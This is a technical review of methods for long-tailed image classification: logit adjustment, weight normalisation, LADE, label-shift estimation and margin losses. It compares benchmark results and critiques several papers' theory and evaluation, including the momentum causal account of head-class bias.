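Weight normalisation, an alternative post-hoc method, divides each class's score by a power of either the length of its weight vector w_y or its prior π_y. The length-based version assumes that common classes have longer weight vectors. This assumption depends on the optimiser and fails under Adam.

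Even when the divisor is the prior itself, dividing can give a different prediction from subtracting the log prior. Suppose the head class has a score of 2 and a prior of 95%, and the tail class has a score of −0.5 and a prior of 5%. Subtracting the log priors gives 2.05 for the head class and 2.50 for the tail class, so the tail class wins. Dividing by the priors gives 2.1 and −10, so the head class wins. Division by a positive number cannot change a score's sign, so a tail class with a negative score can never overtake a class with a positive one, and dividing by priors below 1 widens the gap between them.

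Division is also sensitive to a constant added to both scores. Adding 10 to both leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, and logit adjustment still predicts the tail class. But division now gives 12.6 and 190, so the normalised prediction switches from head to tail.

### Results on synthetic data and on the benchmarks

Menon and colleagues checked the theory on a problem where the right answer is known. They drew points from two round Gaussian clouds centred on (1, 1) and (−1, −1), with 5% of the points from the first. The boundary that minimises balanced error is the line equidistant from the two centres. They fitted a linear classifier to 10,000 points with each loss, tested it on another 10,000, and repeated this 100 times.

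If each coordinate has a variance of one, the Gaussian formulas imply that the plain classifier's ideal boundary shifts towards the rare class, from x₁ + x₂ = 0 to x₁ + x₂ = 1.47. At that boundary, the classifier misclassifies 35% of the rare class and 0.7% of the common class. Its balanced error is 18%, compared with the lowest possible error of 7.9%.

Training with the logit-adjusted loss gave close to the best possible error and nearly the right line. Post-hoc adjustment matched the best possible error at a suitable strength. Weight normalisation made the results worse at every strength. The test isolates the effect of the offset because the best boundary between these clouds is a line, and about 500 rare points are plenty to fit it.

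The benchmarks are less tidy. These are balanced errors in per cent, averaged over five trials, with an imbalance ratio of 100 for both CIFAR datasets:

| Method | CIFAR-10-LT | CIFAR-100-LT | ImageNet-LT | iNaturalist 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 27.16 | 61.64 | 53.11 | 38.66 |
| Adaptive margin | 26.65 | 60.40 | 52.15 | 35.42 |
| Equalised margin | 26.02 | 57.26 | 54.02 | 38.37 |
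| Weight normalisation, best strength | 21.50 | 58.76 | 49.37 | 34.10 |
| Post-hoc adjustment, τ = 1 | 22.60 | 58.24 | 49.66 | 33.98 |
| Post-hoc adjustment, best τ | 19.08 | 57.90 | 49.56 | 33.80 |
| Logit-adjusted loss, τ = 1 | 22.33 | 56.11 | 48.89 | 33.64 |

On ImageNet-LT, the post-hoc correction reduces the error from 53.1% to 49.7%, and the correction in the loss reduces it to 48.9%. Menon and colleagues reported these results in 2020 and took a few of the figures for competing methods from the original papers.

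Weight normalisation is not Fisher consistent, yet at its best strength it slightly outperforms post-hoc adjustment on ImageNet-LT, so Fisher consistency is a poor guide to small differences on real data. τ = 1 can also be well short of optimal. On CIFAR-10-LT, choosing the best strength lowers the error by another 3.5 points. The best-strength rows are somewhat optimistic because they report results at the best parameter value rather than at one fixed in advance.

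Hong and colleagues show the effect of the post-hoc correction more directly, because they report results for the same trained network with and without it. On Places-LT, the correction raised overall accuracy from 31.5% to 38.7%. Few-shot accuracy rose from 12.5% to 29.6%, while many-shot accuracy fell from 46.4% to 43.0%. So the network had learned much more about the rare scenes than its uncorrected predictions reflected.

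Their ImageNet-LT results also cast doubt on the idea that the correction works better inside the loss:

| Training length | Plain softmax | Post-hoc correction | Balanced Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 epochs | 43.1 | 48.9 | 51.4 |
| 180 epochs | 48.2 | 52.8 | 52.1 |

After 90 epochs, Balanced Softmax is 2.5 points more accurate than the post-hoc correction, but after 180 epochs it is 0.7 points less accurate. Doubling the training time also improves plain softmax by about five points, roughly as much as the correction does. Comparing methods trained for different lengths of time is therefore nearly useless here.

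### When the test classes are not equally common

If the test class frequencies are known, their logarithms can be added to the model's scores at prediction time, whichever version of logit adjustment was already applied. Hong and colleagues did this for Balanced Softmax on ImageNet-LT, using the true test frequencies. Accuracy rose from 62.5% to 65.5% on the test set most skewed in the same direction as the training data, and from 39.7% to 49.0% on the one most skewed in the opposite direction.

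They also proposed a new loss, the label distribution disentangling loss (LADE). It starts from the fact that Balanced Softmax determines an image's scores only up to a constant, since adding 10 to all of them leaves the loss unchanged. LADE fixes the constant as well, by pushing the scores towards

f_y(x) = log [ P_u(x | y) / P_u(x) ]

where u denotes a population in which all classes are equally common. If the classes were perfectly separable, the true class would have a score of log C, or 4.6 for a hundred classes.

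To estimate this ratio without modelling photographs, Hong and colleagues use a result known as the Donsker–Varadhan representation. For two distributions P and Q, the function T that maximises

E_P[T] − log E_Q[exp T]

is the log of the ratio of P to Q, up to a constant. Subtracting a penalty of λ (log E_Q[exp T])² removes the freedom in the constant. For each class, P is the distribution of that class's images and Q is the balanced mixture of all classes. Both averages come from the current training batch, with inverse-frequency weights in the second. The full loss is Balanced Softmax plus α times this regulariser, so α = 0 gives Balanced Softmax exactly.

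Adding a constant to all of an image's scores does not change which class scores highest, so with unlimited data the regulariser would not improve accuracy. Any gain has to come from its effect on training with limited data. The gains were small. On the uniform ImageNet-LT test set after 180 epochs, LADE reached 53.0%, against 52.8% for the post-hoc correction. On test sets with a skew of 50, LADE reached 67.4% against 66.6% when the skew ran in the same direction as in training, and 50.0% against 49.0% when it was reversed. LADE's probabilities were also better calibrated than those of the rival methods, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of about 3.5 percentage points.

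### When nobody knows the test frequencies

LADE and the post-hoc correction both need the test prior as an input, but it is often unknown in practice. To handle this, Zhang and colleagues train several experts for different class distributions and use unlabelled test images to weight them. *DirMixE* (2024) treats the test prior as random, drawn from a distribution that covers both different degrees of skew and smaller local variations, and trains a model to do well across that whole range.

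Wei, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Label Shift Correction for Test-Agnostic Long-Tailed Recognition*, instead estimate the test prior and then apply the usual offset. They prove a bound on how far the corrected classifier can be from the best possible one. It is the sum of two terms:

- the error in the network's estimate of the training posterior, weighted by the ratio of estimated test prior to training prior;
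- the distance between the estimated and true test priors, multiplied by the classifier's worst per-class error rate.

A better estimate of the prior shrinks the second term of the bound but cannot compensate for poor posteriors. The bound is also a reason to start from a classifier trained with a class-balanced loss, which should have a lower worst-class error.

Lipton and colleagues' estimator relies on the classifier's confusion matrix, which is hard to measure with a handful of images per tail class. Wei and colleagues use a small neural network instead:

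1. Draw many subsets of the training data with chosen class priors, at imbalance ratios from 100 down to 1/100, where the rare classes have become the common ones.
2. Run the trained classifier on each subset and average its logits over the images.
3. Train the small network to recover the subset's class prior from the averaged logits.
4. Average the classifier's logits over the unlabelled test images and feed the result to the small network.
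5. Add the log of the estimated prior to each test image's logits.

The last step does not subtract the training prior, since a class-balanced loss has already removed it and subtracting it again would correct twice.

Classifiers trained for long-tailed data tend to inflate the logits of tail classes, which makes almost any test set look tail-heavy. The method therefore sets the smallest logits of each test image to zero before estimating the prior. It chooses how many to clip by comparing the estimated totals for head and tail classes.

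Wei and colleagues report that the method beat earlier ones on three benchmarks, especially when the test classes were not equally common. The method needs a sizeable batch of test images, all from the same population. The small network also learns from images that the classifier has already trained on, whose logits may be more extreme than those of new images.

### Guarantees for restricted models

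Fisher consistency assumes that the classifier can be any function. Real classifiers belong to a limited family, such as linear models with bounded weights, and the member that minimizes the training loss may not minimize balanced error. *Improved Balanced Classification with Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions* (Cortes, Mohri and Zhong, 2025) studies this problem.

They give an example in which the logit-adjusted loss fails to minimize balanced error even at τ = 1, the only value at which they find it Fisher consistent. One class has a prior of 1/8, and the models are linear with weight vectors of a fixed length. The line x₂ = 0 has the lowest balanced error. Minimizing the inverse-frequency-weighted loss gives this line, but minimizing the logit-adjusted loss gives a line at a different angle.

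Their general results are bounds of a more useful kind than Fisher consistency. Let t be the amount by which a model's expected training loss exceeds the lowest value in its family. The bounds limit how far the model's balanced error can then be from the best in the family. In the simplest case, where the family is rich enough to reach the lowest possible loss, the limits are

- √(2t) / π_min for the logit-adjusted loss
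- √(2t) / √π_min for inverse-frequency weighting

where π_min is the prior of the rarest class and the error is the sum of the per-class error rates. The first bound applies only to families that can produce any combination of scores for any image. The second also covers families with bounded scores.

On ImageNet-LT, 1/π_min is about 23,000 and 1/√π_min about 152, but much of this difference comes from the scale of the weights, since inverse-frequency weights average 1,000 when there are 1,000 classes. Rescaling them to average one raises the second constant to about 4,800 and reduces weighting's advantage to a factor of five. Neither guarantee is of much practical use. Guaranteeing an average error within one percentage point of the best would require an excess loss below one ten-millionth for logit adjustment and about two millionths for rescaled weighting, which nobody could verify with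 115,846 images.

Cortes and colleagues recommend two new losses. Both replace −log p with (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the softmax probability of the true class and q is between 0 and 1. This limits the loss from any single image. The value q = 0 stands for the usual logarithm.

The Generalized Logit-Adjusted loss adds log π_y / (1 − q) to each logit. The factor 1/(1 − q) is there because the best fit under the new loss raises the class posteriors to the power 1/(1 − q), so the offset has to grow by the same factor to cancel the frequencies. At q = 0 this is the ordinary logit-adjusted loss. (The similarly named Generalized Logit Adjustment is a separate method for the class bias of pre-trained models.)

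The Generalized Class-Aware weighted loss uses inverse-frequency weights and divides all the scores of an image from class y by a number ρ_y before the softmax. In the experiments, ρ_y was proportional to the cube root of the number of images in that class.

Cortes and colleagues compared these with older losses on a ResNet-32. The results below are average errors in per cent at an imbalance ratio of 100, converted from the summed class errors they report. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes of small photographs.

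| Loss | CIFAR-10-LT | CIFAR-100-LT | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 27.2 | 61.5 | 53.5 |
| Inverse-frequency weights | 28.0 | 62.2 | 56.3 |
| Logit-adjusted, τ = 1 | 22.3 | 56.2 | 51.4 |
| Generalized Class-Aware weighted | 21.9 | 54.0 | 50.7 |
| Generalized Logit-Adjusted | 20.7 | 53.7 | 50.4 |

They suggest the Generalized Logit-Adjusted loss for moderate imbalance and the Generalized Class-Aware weighted loss for extreme imbalance or restricted models. At an imbalance ratio of 1,000, the class-aware loss performed slightly better on all three datasets. On CIFAR-100-LT, its summed error was 33.2, compared with 34.0 for the logit-adjusted loss, with standard deviations of over 0.5.

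The bounds give plain inverse-frequency weighting a better guarantee than ordinary cross-entropy, but it did worse on all three datasets. The logit-adjusted loss clearly beat both. The class-aware loss must therefore owe a lot of its success to q and ρ_y.

The values of ρ_y also weaken its theoretical case. Cortes and colleagues prove their bounds with every ρ_y equal to one and write that the argument extends to unequal values. But if two classes have priors of 95% and 5%, minimising the expected loss with cube-root values produces a classifier that predicts the rare class once its probability exceeds 1.9%. The threshold that minimises balanced error is 5%, so with unlimited data this version would over-correct.

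The size of the gains is also uncertain. Cortes and colleagues used validation data to choose q for the Generalized Logit-Adjusted loss from ten values, including 0, which gives the ordinary version, whereas the ordinary version had nothing to tune. They also thinned the test sets in the same way as the training sets. CIFAR-100 has 100 test images per class, so thinning at a ratio of 100 leaves one in the smallest class, and the error rate for that class in any run is either 0% or 100%.

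## Why having few images is a different problem from having the wrong frequencies

Logit adjustment removes the influence of class frequencies on a classifier's scores, but it adds no information about what a rare class looks like. Menon and colleagues say at the start of their paper that a shortage of images makes it hard to generalise to rare classes, and that ordinary training also favours the common ones. Their theory covers only the bias towards common classes.

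### Correct priors, five images

Suppose a head class has 1,000 training images and a tail class has 5. The prior offset between them is ln 200 ≈ 5.3, and subtracting it exactly removes the effect of the frequencies. But the classifier still has to estimate P(x | y) for the tail class from only 5 images.

A simple model with two classes shows how much this can matter. The features of each class form a round Gaussian cloud in 100 dimensions, with a variance of one in every direction, and the two centres are 3 units apart. A classifier that knows both centres and treats the classes as equally common assigns each image to the nearer centre and misclassifies 6.7% of each class.

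Now suppose the classifier estimates each class's centre by averaging that class's training images. The average of 1,000 images is about 0.3 units from the true centre. The average of five is about 4.5 units away, which is more than the distance between the classes. A new tail image is therefore usually closer to the estimated head centre than to the estimated tail centre. The classifier gets about 84% of tail images and under 1% of head images wrong, even though its priors are correct.

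Raising the tail class's score by a further 10 or so brings both error rates to about 20%. No offset can lower their average further unless the estimated centres change. With 1,000 images in each class, the error would be about 7%. Having few images can therefore bias a classifier towards the head class in a way that looks like the effect of a wrong prior. A larger offset removes this bias but not the excess error.

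Deep networks don't classify by the nearest average, but Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025), in *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, describe a related effect in linear classifiers. They mostly study support vector machines, which choose the boundary with the largest margin (the distance to the nearest training point). Duplicating every point in a class would change the class frequencies but not this boundary, which is affected by the number of distinct points.

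In one simulation, Lyu and colleagues drew 10,000 points in 4,000 dimensions, 15% of them from the minority class. Within each class, the scores of new points followed a bell curve. The scores of training points followed the same curve, except that training had pushed every score below the margin up to it. This affected more than half of the minority training scores. New minority points didn't get this push, so many landed on the wrong side of the boundary. Lyu and colleagues found the same pattern in ResNet-18 features of two CIFAR-10 classes, with 555 training images in total.

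### What consistency leaves open

Fisher consistency concerns the classifier with the lowest expected loss over the population, but training minimises the average loss over the training images. If the classifier can represent any function, it can memorise those images by giving each one a very high score for its true class, while behaving arbitrarily on all others. Its training loss is then almost zero, whether or not the loss function is consistent. If a class has only five training images, many classifiers will fit all five, and consistency does not determine which of those classifiers will recognise a sixth.

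*Balancing the Scales* (Cortes, Mao and colleagues, 2025) calls consistency "inherently asymptotic" for this reason. Requiring consistency still rules out losses that would go wrong even with unlimited data, but inverse-frequency weighting is consistent and did worse than plain cross-entropy in experiments by Cortes, Mohri and Zhong.

### Why loss weights fade

Byrd and Lipton offer a reason for results like this one in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018). Once a two-class network scores an image's true class above the other class by a large lead m, the loss on that image is about e^(−m). Multiplying the loss by 256 has the same effect as reducing the lead by ln 256 ≈ 5.5, which is a large change to a lead of 5 but a very small change to a lead of 500. Without regularisation, a network that classifies every training image correctly can keep lowering its loss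 by scaling up its scores. This increases the leads, so the loss weights matter less and less. For linear classifiers, Soudry and colleagues had proved that the boundary approaches the one with the largest margin, which depends only on where the training points lie.

The same algebra applies to an offset inside the training loss, since adding Δ to the exponent multiplies the loss by e^Δ once the lead is large. The effect of logit adjustment during training can therefore also fade if training continues long enough on data that the network can separate.

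Byrd and Lipton trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs, with 5,000 CIFAR-10 images of each and loss weights from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights strongly affected predictions early in training. After 1,000 epochs, there was no clear relation between the weights and the share of test images that the network labelled as dogs. Networks with different weights agreed on 82% of test labels on average, against 78% for networks that differed only in their random seed. (The first figure compares majority votes over nine seeds, which smooths out some of the randomness.)

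They also made the data imbalanced by removing images from one class, then reduced the weight of the other class by the same factor. The networks still favoured the class with more images, so the weights did not cancel the effect of having more distinct images.

L2 regularisation, which penalises large network weights, restored part of the faded effect, as did batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not. Byrd and Lipton object that the strength of a class correction then depends on an unrelated setting, the amount of regularisation. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later analysed the fading formally.

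Their results only partly apply to long-tailed benchmarks. The ResNets used there normally have both batch normalisation and L2 regularisation, and the fading began long after the networks had reached perfect training accuracy. The plain softmax network on ImageNet-LT never reached that accuracy, because it misclassified most of its few-shot training images.

### A larger margin for smaller classes

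*Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss* (Cao, Wei and colleagues, 2019) addresses how close the boundary should lie to each class when a network fits all its training images. It uses a generalisation bound, which is an upper limit on test error that holds with high probability. The paper defines an image's margin as the score of its true class minus the highest other score, and the margin γ_j of class j as the smallest margin among that class's training images.

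Their derivation assumes that P(x | y) is the same in training and test, and that the data are separable, meaning that the network classifies every training image correctly. The error on class j is then at most of the order of

(1/γ_j) √(K / n_j) + (log n) / √n_j

where K measures the complexity of the family of networks, n_j is the number of images in the class and n is the total. A class with few images can compensate partly by having a larger margin.

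With two classes, changing the network's bias term shifts the boundary towards one class and away from the other, so γ₁ + γ₂ stays constant. Ignoring the smaller term and the common factor K, the task is to minimise

1/(γ₁√n₁) + 1/(γ₂√n₂)

Setting the derivative to zero under this constraint gives γ₁²√n₁ = γ₂²√n₂, so each margin should be proportional to n_j^(−1/4). For classes of 1,000 and 5 images, the tail margin should be 200^(1/4) ≈ 3.8 times the head margin.

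In this example, moving the boundary from the midpoint to its best position lowers the minimised sum by about a quarter. Raising the tail class to 1,000 images, with the boundary at the midpoint, would lower it by a factor of about 7.6. These figures describe a bound rather than an error rate, but the comparison again shows that moving the boundary can do little to make up for missing images.

The exponent is uncertain, since Cao and colleagues note that a tighter kind of bound would give −1/3 instead of −1/4. They derive the rule for two classes only, then apply it to any number of classes by subtracting C / n_y^(1/4) from the true class's score in the softmax loss, where C is tuned. This adaptive margin is not Fisher consistent. Menon and colleagues point out that the margin bound assumes two separable classes, while the inconsistency arises with many classes that may overlap.

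Cao and colleagues also proposed deferred re-weighting, which trains without class weights until the last drop in the learning rate and then adds them. These are their test errors in per cent, with an imbalance ratio of 100 for both CIFAR datasets:

| Method | CIFAR-10-LT | CIFAR-100-LT | iNaturalist 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 29.64 | 61.68 | 42.86 |
| Deferred re-weighting | 25.14 | 59.34 | 36.27 |
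| Deferred re-weighting, same margin for all classes | 24.94 | 59.49 | – |
| Deferred re-weighting, larger margins for rare classes | 22.97 | 57.96 | 32.00 |

A uniform margin adds almost nothing to deferred re-weighting, while margins that depend on class size lower the error by a further 1.4 to 4.3 points. This supports giving rare classes larger margins, though it does not test the exponent that relates margin to class size.

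### What a class-by-class bound adds

The margin bound does not explain why deferring the weights helps, and Cao and colleagues left the question open. *A Unified Generalization Analysis of Re-Weighting and Logit-Adjustment for Imbalanced Learning* (2023) traces the gap to a technical shortcut. Earlier proofs describe the loss by a single Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the loss can change as the scores change. One constant for all classes hides any difference in how the loss treats them. The 2023 analysis uses a separate constant μ_y for each class, and the main term of its bound on the balanced loss is proportional to

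(1 / (C π_min)) Σ_y μ_y √π_y

where C is the number of classes and π_min the prior of the rarest. For a loss with class weights α_y and additive offsets, μ_y is proportional to α_y (1 − p_y). Here p_y is roughly the softmax probability, offset included, that the network gives the true class on its worst-fitted training image from class y.

The weights therefore counteract the factor √π_y in the bound, and the offsets act through p_y. Deferring the weights helps because large tail weights from the start leave the head images poorly fitted, so p_y is low for those classes. Training without weights first and adding them later fits both head and tail classes reasonably well. The experimental results are consistent with this, although they use training accuracy as a stand-in for p_y.

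The bound also predicts that class weights will conflict with losses that multiply each class's score by a factor that is larger for common classes. On CIFAR-100-LT at a ratio of 100, a loss with such factors reached a balanced accuracy of 41.8%. Adding deferred re-weighting lowered this to 41.3% with the factors left on, but raised it to 43.0% when they were switched off for the weighted phase. On CIFAR-10-LT, deferred re-weighting helped even with the factors left on (80.1% against 78.8%), so the conflict doesn't always outweigh the benefit of re-weighting.

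The bound is weak as a guarantee. The factor 1/(C π_min) is about 23 on ImageNet-LT, and the analysis shows an improvement over the older type of bound only if μ_y falls faster than 1/n_y as classes grow. The bound is more useful for understanding how the parts of a loss interact than for predicting test error.

### Tuning the strength of the offset

Zhu and colleagues study how limited data affect logit adjustment. They write the strength of the logit-adjusted loss as β instead of τ, where β = 0 is the plain softmax and β = 1 is Balanced Softmax. They give two arguments for treating β as adjustable.

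One argument for the offset concerns gradients. Under the plain softmax, the first training step favours large classes. With β = 1, the offset changes the starting probability of class y from 1/C to n_y/N, its share of the N training images. The class's own images then push its weights up by n_y (1 − n_y/N), and all other images push them down by the same amount, (N − n_y) n_y/N, so the net push is zero for every class. This argument supports β = 1 but gives no reason to go higher. Multiplying every class size by 1,000 would leave the relative pushes unchanged, so the argument doesn't depend on images being scarce.

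Zhu and colleagues also measured these pushes over one epoch with the network held fixed. Under the plain softmax, head classes had a larger net upward push relative to their total push than tail classes did. The β that Zhu and colleagues chose narrowed this difference and sometimes reversed it.

The other argument compares average predicted probabilities on the ImageNet-LT training images. A reference network trained on the full, balanced ImageNet gave few-shot classes 280% more probability on average than their share of the images. A network trained on ImageNet-LT gave them 13% less. Zhu and colleagues use the ratio of the two networks' averages as the correction for each class and approximate it by a power of the class size, a step they describe as heuristic. Their own averages for ImageNet-LT imply a power of only about 0.5, but their search for β started at 1.0, so the values they used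 come from the search, not from this argument.

The search did find improvements. Average test recall over five runs, in per cent, was:

| Dataset | β = 1, all classes | Chosen β, all classes | β = 1, tail | Chosen β, tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-LT, ratio 100 | 79.02 | 81.43 | 71.43 | 81.90 |
| CIFAR-100-LT, ratio 100 | 45.58 | 45.98 | 28.74 | 29.65 |
| ImageNet-LT | 51.06 | 51.56 | 29.36 | 32.91 |
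| Places-LT | 29.42 | 30.11 | 18.52 | 24.20 |
| iNaturalist 2018 | 69.44 | 70.20 | 69.63 | 70.06 |

The gain on CIFAR-10-LT is large and well outside the variation between runs, unlike the gain on ImageNet-LT. Zhu and colleagues report the ImageNet-LT gain as statistically significant, but their means and standard deviations (0.82 and 0.65) give a t-statistic of only about 1.1.

The way they chose β also favours the tuned version in the comparison with β = 1, which needs no tuning. They tried values from 1.0 to 1.3 in steps of 0.1, and higher ones where the trend suggested it. For Places-LT, they kept 1.3 because it had the highest recall on the test set, and they describe no separate validation set. During the search, β = 1.3 scored 30.65%, but its five-run average was 30.11%, a typical drop when someone picks the best of several noisy results. Selection on test data is unlikely to account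 for the 2.4-point gain on CIFAR-10-LT, but it could account for much of the half-point gains.

### Whether the disparity depends on the test distribution

Zhu and colleagues argue that the problem with tail classes is "fundamentally independent of the testing data distribution". To measure it, they add each group's (head, medium and tail) training error to its relative drop in recall from training to test, both in per cent. The "model imbalance level" is the highest total minus the lowest.

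In one sense the claim is true by definition, because under label shift a class's recall does not depend on how common the class is in the test set. The test frequencies determine only whether unequal recall is a fault, so the claim does not refute the frequency account.

The drop from training to test recall is a different matter, and the Places-LT results show it most clearly. Recall in per cent at two values of β was:

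| β | Images | Head | Medium | Tail | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | Training | 81.95 | 85.79 | 84.96 | 84.25 |
| 1.3 | Test | 34.85 | 29.90 | 24.65 | 30.65 |
| 1.6 | Training | 76.87 | 83.82 | 87.30 | 82.00 |
| 1.6 | Test | 31.17 | 29.68 | 29.35 | 30.15 |

At β = 1.3, the network's recall on training images is slightly higher for tail classes than for head classes, so it is no longer biased toward the head on those images. On test images, tail recall is still ten points lower than head recall, which suggests that the network had too few tail images to learn from.

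Raising β to 1.6 nearly equalises test recall across the three groups, reducing the imbalance level from about 10.5 to 3.5. Average recall falls by half a point, because the gains in the tail come with losses in the head. Similarly, in the Gaussian example, an oversized offset balances the errors but doesn't restore the accuracy that more images would bring. The best β can therefore exceed one even when the class frequencies are known exactly, because the offset also compensates for poor estimates. Overconfident scores would also raise the best β, since a fixed offset matters less when all the scores are inflated. These experiments do not separate the two causes.

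The limits of an offset are clearest in the most extreme dataset, which Zhu and colleagues built by cropping objects from LVIS images. Its class sizes range from 1 to 50,550. Going from the plain softmax to β = 1 raised medium-class recall from 8.99% to 23.92%, but tail recall only from 0.33% to 2.42%. Tuning β brought tail recall to 3.33%.

Some methods try to improve the estimate of P(x | y) itself. *BAPE* (2025) explicitly estimates the parameters of a Bayes classifier and adjusts for differences between training and test images within each class. Contrastive learning trains the backbone to give images of the same class similar features. When Zhu and colleagues combined BCL, a contrastive method, with Balanced Softmax on ImageNet-LT, few-shot recall was 36.26%, compared with 29.36% for Balanced Softmax alone, and many-shot recall was 66.04%, compared with 62.09%. The training schedules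 differed, so the comparison is not exact, but a stronger offset on the same network would have raised few-shot recall while lowering many-shot recall.

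## Optimiser momentum as a common cause of features and predictions

Tang and colleagues treat the momentum of the optimiser, the procedure that updates a network's weights during training, as the confounder behind long-tailed bias. Explanations based on mismatched class frequencies or a shortage of images do not involve the optimiser. If momentum is the confounder, the same long-tailed data should produce less bias when the optimiser has less momentum.

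### The variables and the arrows

Momentum is a running sum of past gradients. At each step t, the optimiser computes the gradient g_t of the loss on the current batch, then updates a velocity v and the network's weights θ:

v_t = μ v_{t−1} + g_t

θ_t = θ_{t−1} − lr · v_t

Here lr is the learning rate and μ is the decay rate, usually 0.9. At that rate, a gradient keeps about 35% of its weight in the velocity after ten steps.

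The causal graph has four variables:

- M is the momentum, meaning the term μ v at the end of training.
- X is the feature vector h that the backbone computes for an image.
- D is the part of h that lies along the head direction, a unit vector d̂ that supposedly points towards the features of the head classes. Its value is d = (h · d̂) d̂.
- Y is the prediction, meaning the logits.

Five arrows connect the variables. M → X is included because the optimiser used momentum to train the backbone. X → D and M → D are included because the projection depends on both the feature vector and the head direction, and Tang and colleagues hold that momentum determines the head direction. D → Y and X → Y represent two parts of the logit. For a linear classifier without offsets, the score w_y · h is the sum of w_y · d, from the head component, and w_y · (h − d), from the remainder.

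One of the two important paths through D in this graph is the backdoor path X ← M → D → Y, which connects features and predictions through their common cause, M. Tang and colleagues attribute spurious correlation to this path, such as when a tail image is assigned to a head class that its features do not support.

"Long-Tailed Classification by Keeping the Good and Removing the Bad Momentum Causal Effect" treats the mediated path X → D → Y as partly useful, because resemblance to a common class is evidence about a rare one. In its example, mistaking a warthog for a pig, a head class, is a better error than mistaking it for a car. A good classifier would recognise that the animal looks like a pig and then use the tusks to tell the two apart.

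The momentum account also offers an explanation for why rebalancing helps the classifier but harms the backbone. On this account, rebalancing the whole of training destroys the useful relations between classes along with the bias, while retraining only the classifier keeps the relations the backbone learned from the original data. The method proposed with this account normalises the classifier and subtracts part of the head component at prediction time, and is meant to achieve the same result in one stage.

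The explanation depends on three premises:

- Head classes dominate the momentum when the data are long-tailed.
- The moving average of the features gives the head direction.
- M is a variable that backdoor adjustment can average over.

### Do head classes need momentum to dominate?

Tang and colleagues support the claim that head classes dominate with a model that has two weights and two classes. Every image of class A has the gradient (1, 1), and every image of class B has (−1, 1). With 50 images of each, the mean gradient is (0, 1), which favours neither class. With 99 images of A and one of B, the mean is (0.98, 1), almost the same as A's gradient. They conclude that momentum then pushes the backbone towards producing head-like features.

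But this calculation uses the mean gradient and does not include μ, so plain gradient descent, with μ = 0, also moves along (0.98, 1) on average. Momentum increases the size of that movement but does not change its direction. A gradient g adds g to the velocity immediately, μg at the next step, μ²g at the step after that, and so on, so in total it moves the weights by lr · g / (1 − μ). At μ = 0.9, every image moves the weights ten times as far as it would without momentum, whatever its class.

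Momentum does change the timing. Suppose a long run of A images has brought the velocity to (10, 10) when the B image arrives. Without momentum, that step would follow (−1, 1). With μ = 0.9, it follows

0.9 × (10, 10) + (−1, 1) = (8, 10)

This still points mostly in A's direction, which fits Tang and colleagues' remark that momentum usually dominates the velocity. But the first coordinate then stays below 10 for many more steps, and the shortfalls add up to 20, whereas without momentum, replacing an A image with a B image would cause a single shortfall of 2. Momentum therefore delays the B image's influence but multiplies it by ten, the same factor as every other image's.

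The delay could matter in a real network, where the gradients change as the weights move. In Tang and colleagues' ImageNet-LT experiments, with batches of 512 images, an image from a five-image class appears about once every 45 batches. By then, less than 1% of the previous image's contribution is left in the velocity. The toy example can't show whether the delay hurts the tail classes, which is an empirical question. The long gaps between images come from the class sizes.

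There are also reasons to expect a bias towards the head without momentum. Zhu and colleagues' formula for the initial push on a class's weights, C · n_y − N, has no momentum term. In the earlier two-class example, minimising the expected cross-entropy with any optimiser would give the head class a probability of 86% for an image that looks more typical of the tail.

An experiment on a much simpler model supports the same conclusion. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024) trains a linear softmax classifier with gradient descent and with Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight. The class frequencies are roughly proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, unrelated to the labels. Gradient descent made less progress than Adam on the rare classes.

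A linear classifier has no backbone, so its input features stay fixed and momentum cannot affect them (there is no arrow M → X), yet the rare classes still fell behind. Adam, in its usual form, also keeps a moving average of past gradients, so the presence of such an average does not explain why gradient descent did worse. The experiment measures progress on training data and does not show how well a model trained with either optimiser would classify new images.

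### Is the head direction more than the mean feature?

Tang and colleagues' second premise is their Assumption 1. It defines the head direction from a moving average of features with the same decay rate as the momentum:

h̄_t = μ h̄_{t−1} + h_t

d̂ = h̄_T / ‖h̄_T‖

where T is the last training step and h_t can be read as the average feature vector of batch t. They give two reasons for using it. The head classes supply most of the samples and vary less than the many tail classes, so the average should settle on a stable direction. They also appeal to the central limit theorem to argue that the effects of the skewed weights follow a normal distribution despite the network's non-linear layers, so that a moving average of features can stand in for the direction.

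The second argument has a gap because the central limit theorem does not convert momentum into the head direction. Momentum is an average of gradients, with one number for every weight in the network, whereas the head direction is an average of features, which are about two thousand numbers per image. The theorem describes how averages of many random quantities are distributed.

The decay rate also makes little difference to d̂. At μ = 0.9, the moving average has an effective length of about ten batches, or 5,120 images, which is 4.4% of ImageNet-LT. Its statistical precision matches that of a plain average over 19 batches, or 9,728 images, because older batches still contribute.

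If the batches are random and the network has nearly stopped changing, the moving average points in almost the same direction as the mean feature of the whole training set. When put on the same scale, the two averages differ by about 1% of the typical distance between a feature vector and the mean. Tang and colleagues reduced the learning rate to zero by the end of training, so the network would have barely changed over the last few dozen batches.

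The page for their code, *Long-Tailed-Recognition.pytorch*, describes what the method needs at prediction time simply as "an average feature".

The mean feature has a simple form:

mean feature = Σ_y π_y · (mean feature of class y)

The vector leans towards the head because head classes have larger priors π_y. On ImageNet-LT, the many-shot classes have 77% of the weight in this sum and the few-shot classes 1.4%, but no single class has more than 1.1%. "Head direction" is therefore a slightly misleading name for a vector that also contains what all the classes have in common.

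The component that image features have in common may matter more than momentum. Features in a standard ResNet can't be negative, so the feature vectors of different images tend to share a sizeable component. About 45 batches pass between two appearances of a five-image class, and each image in them pushes the class's weight vector w_y away from its own features. If the network assigns similar probabilities to y for all these images, their combined effect is to push w_y roughly away from the mean feature, and the class ends up with a low score along that direction. Subtracting the shared component could then help tail classes even if the optimiser didn't use momentum.

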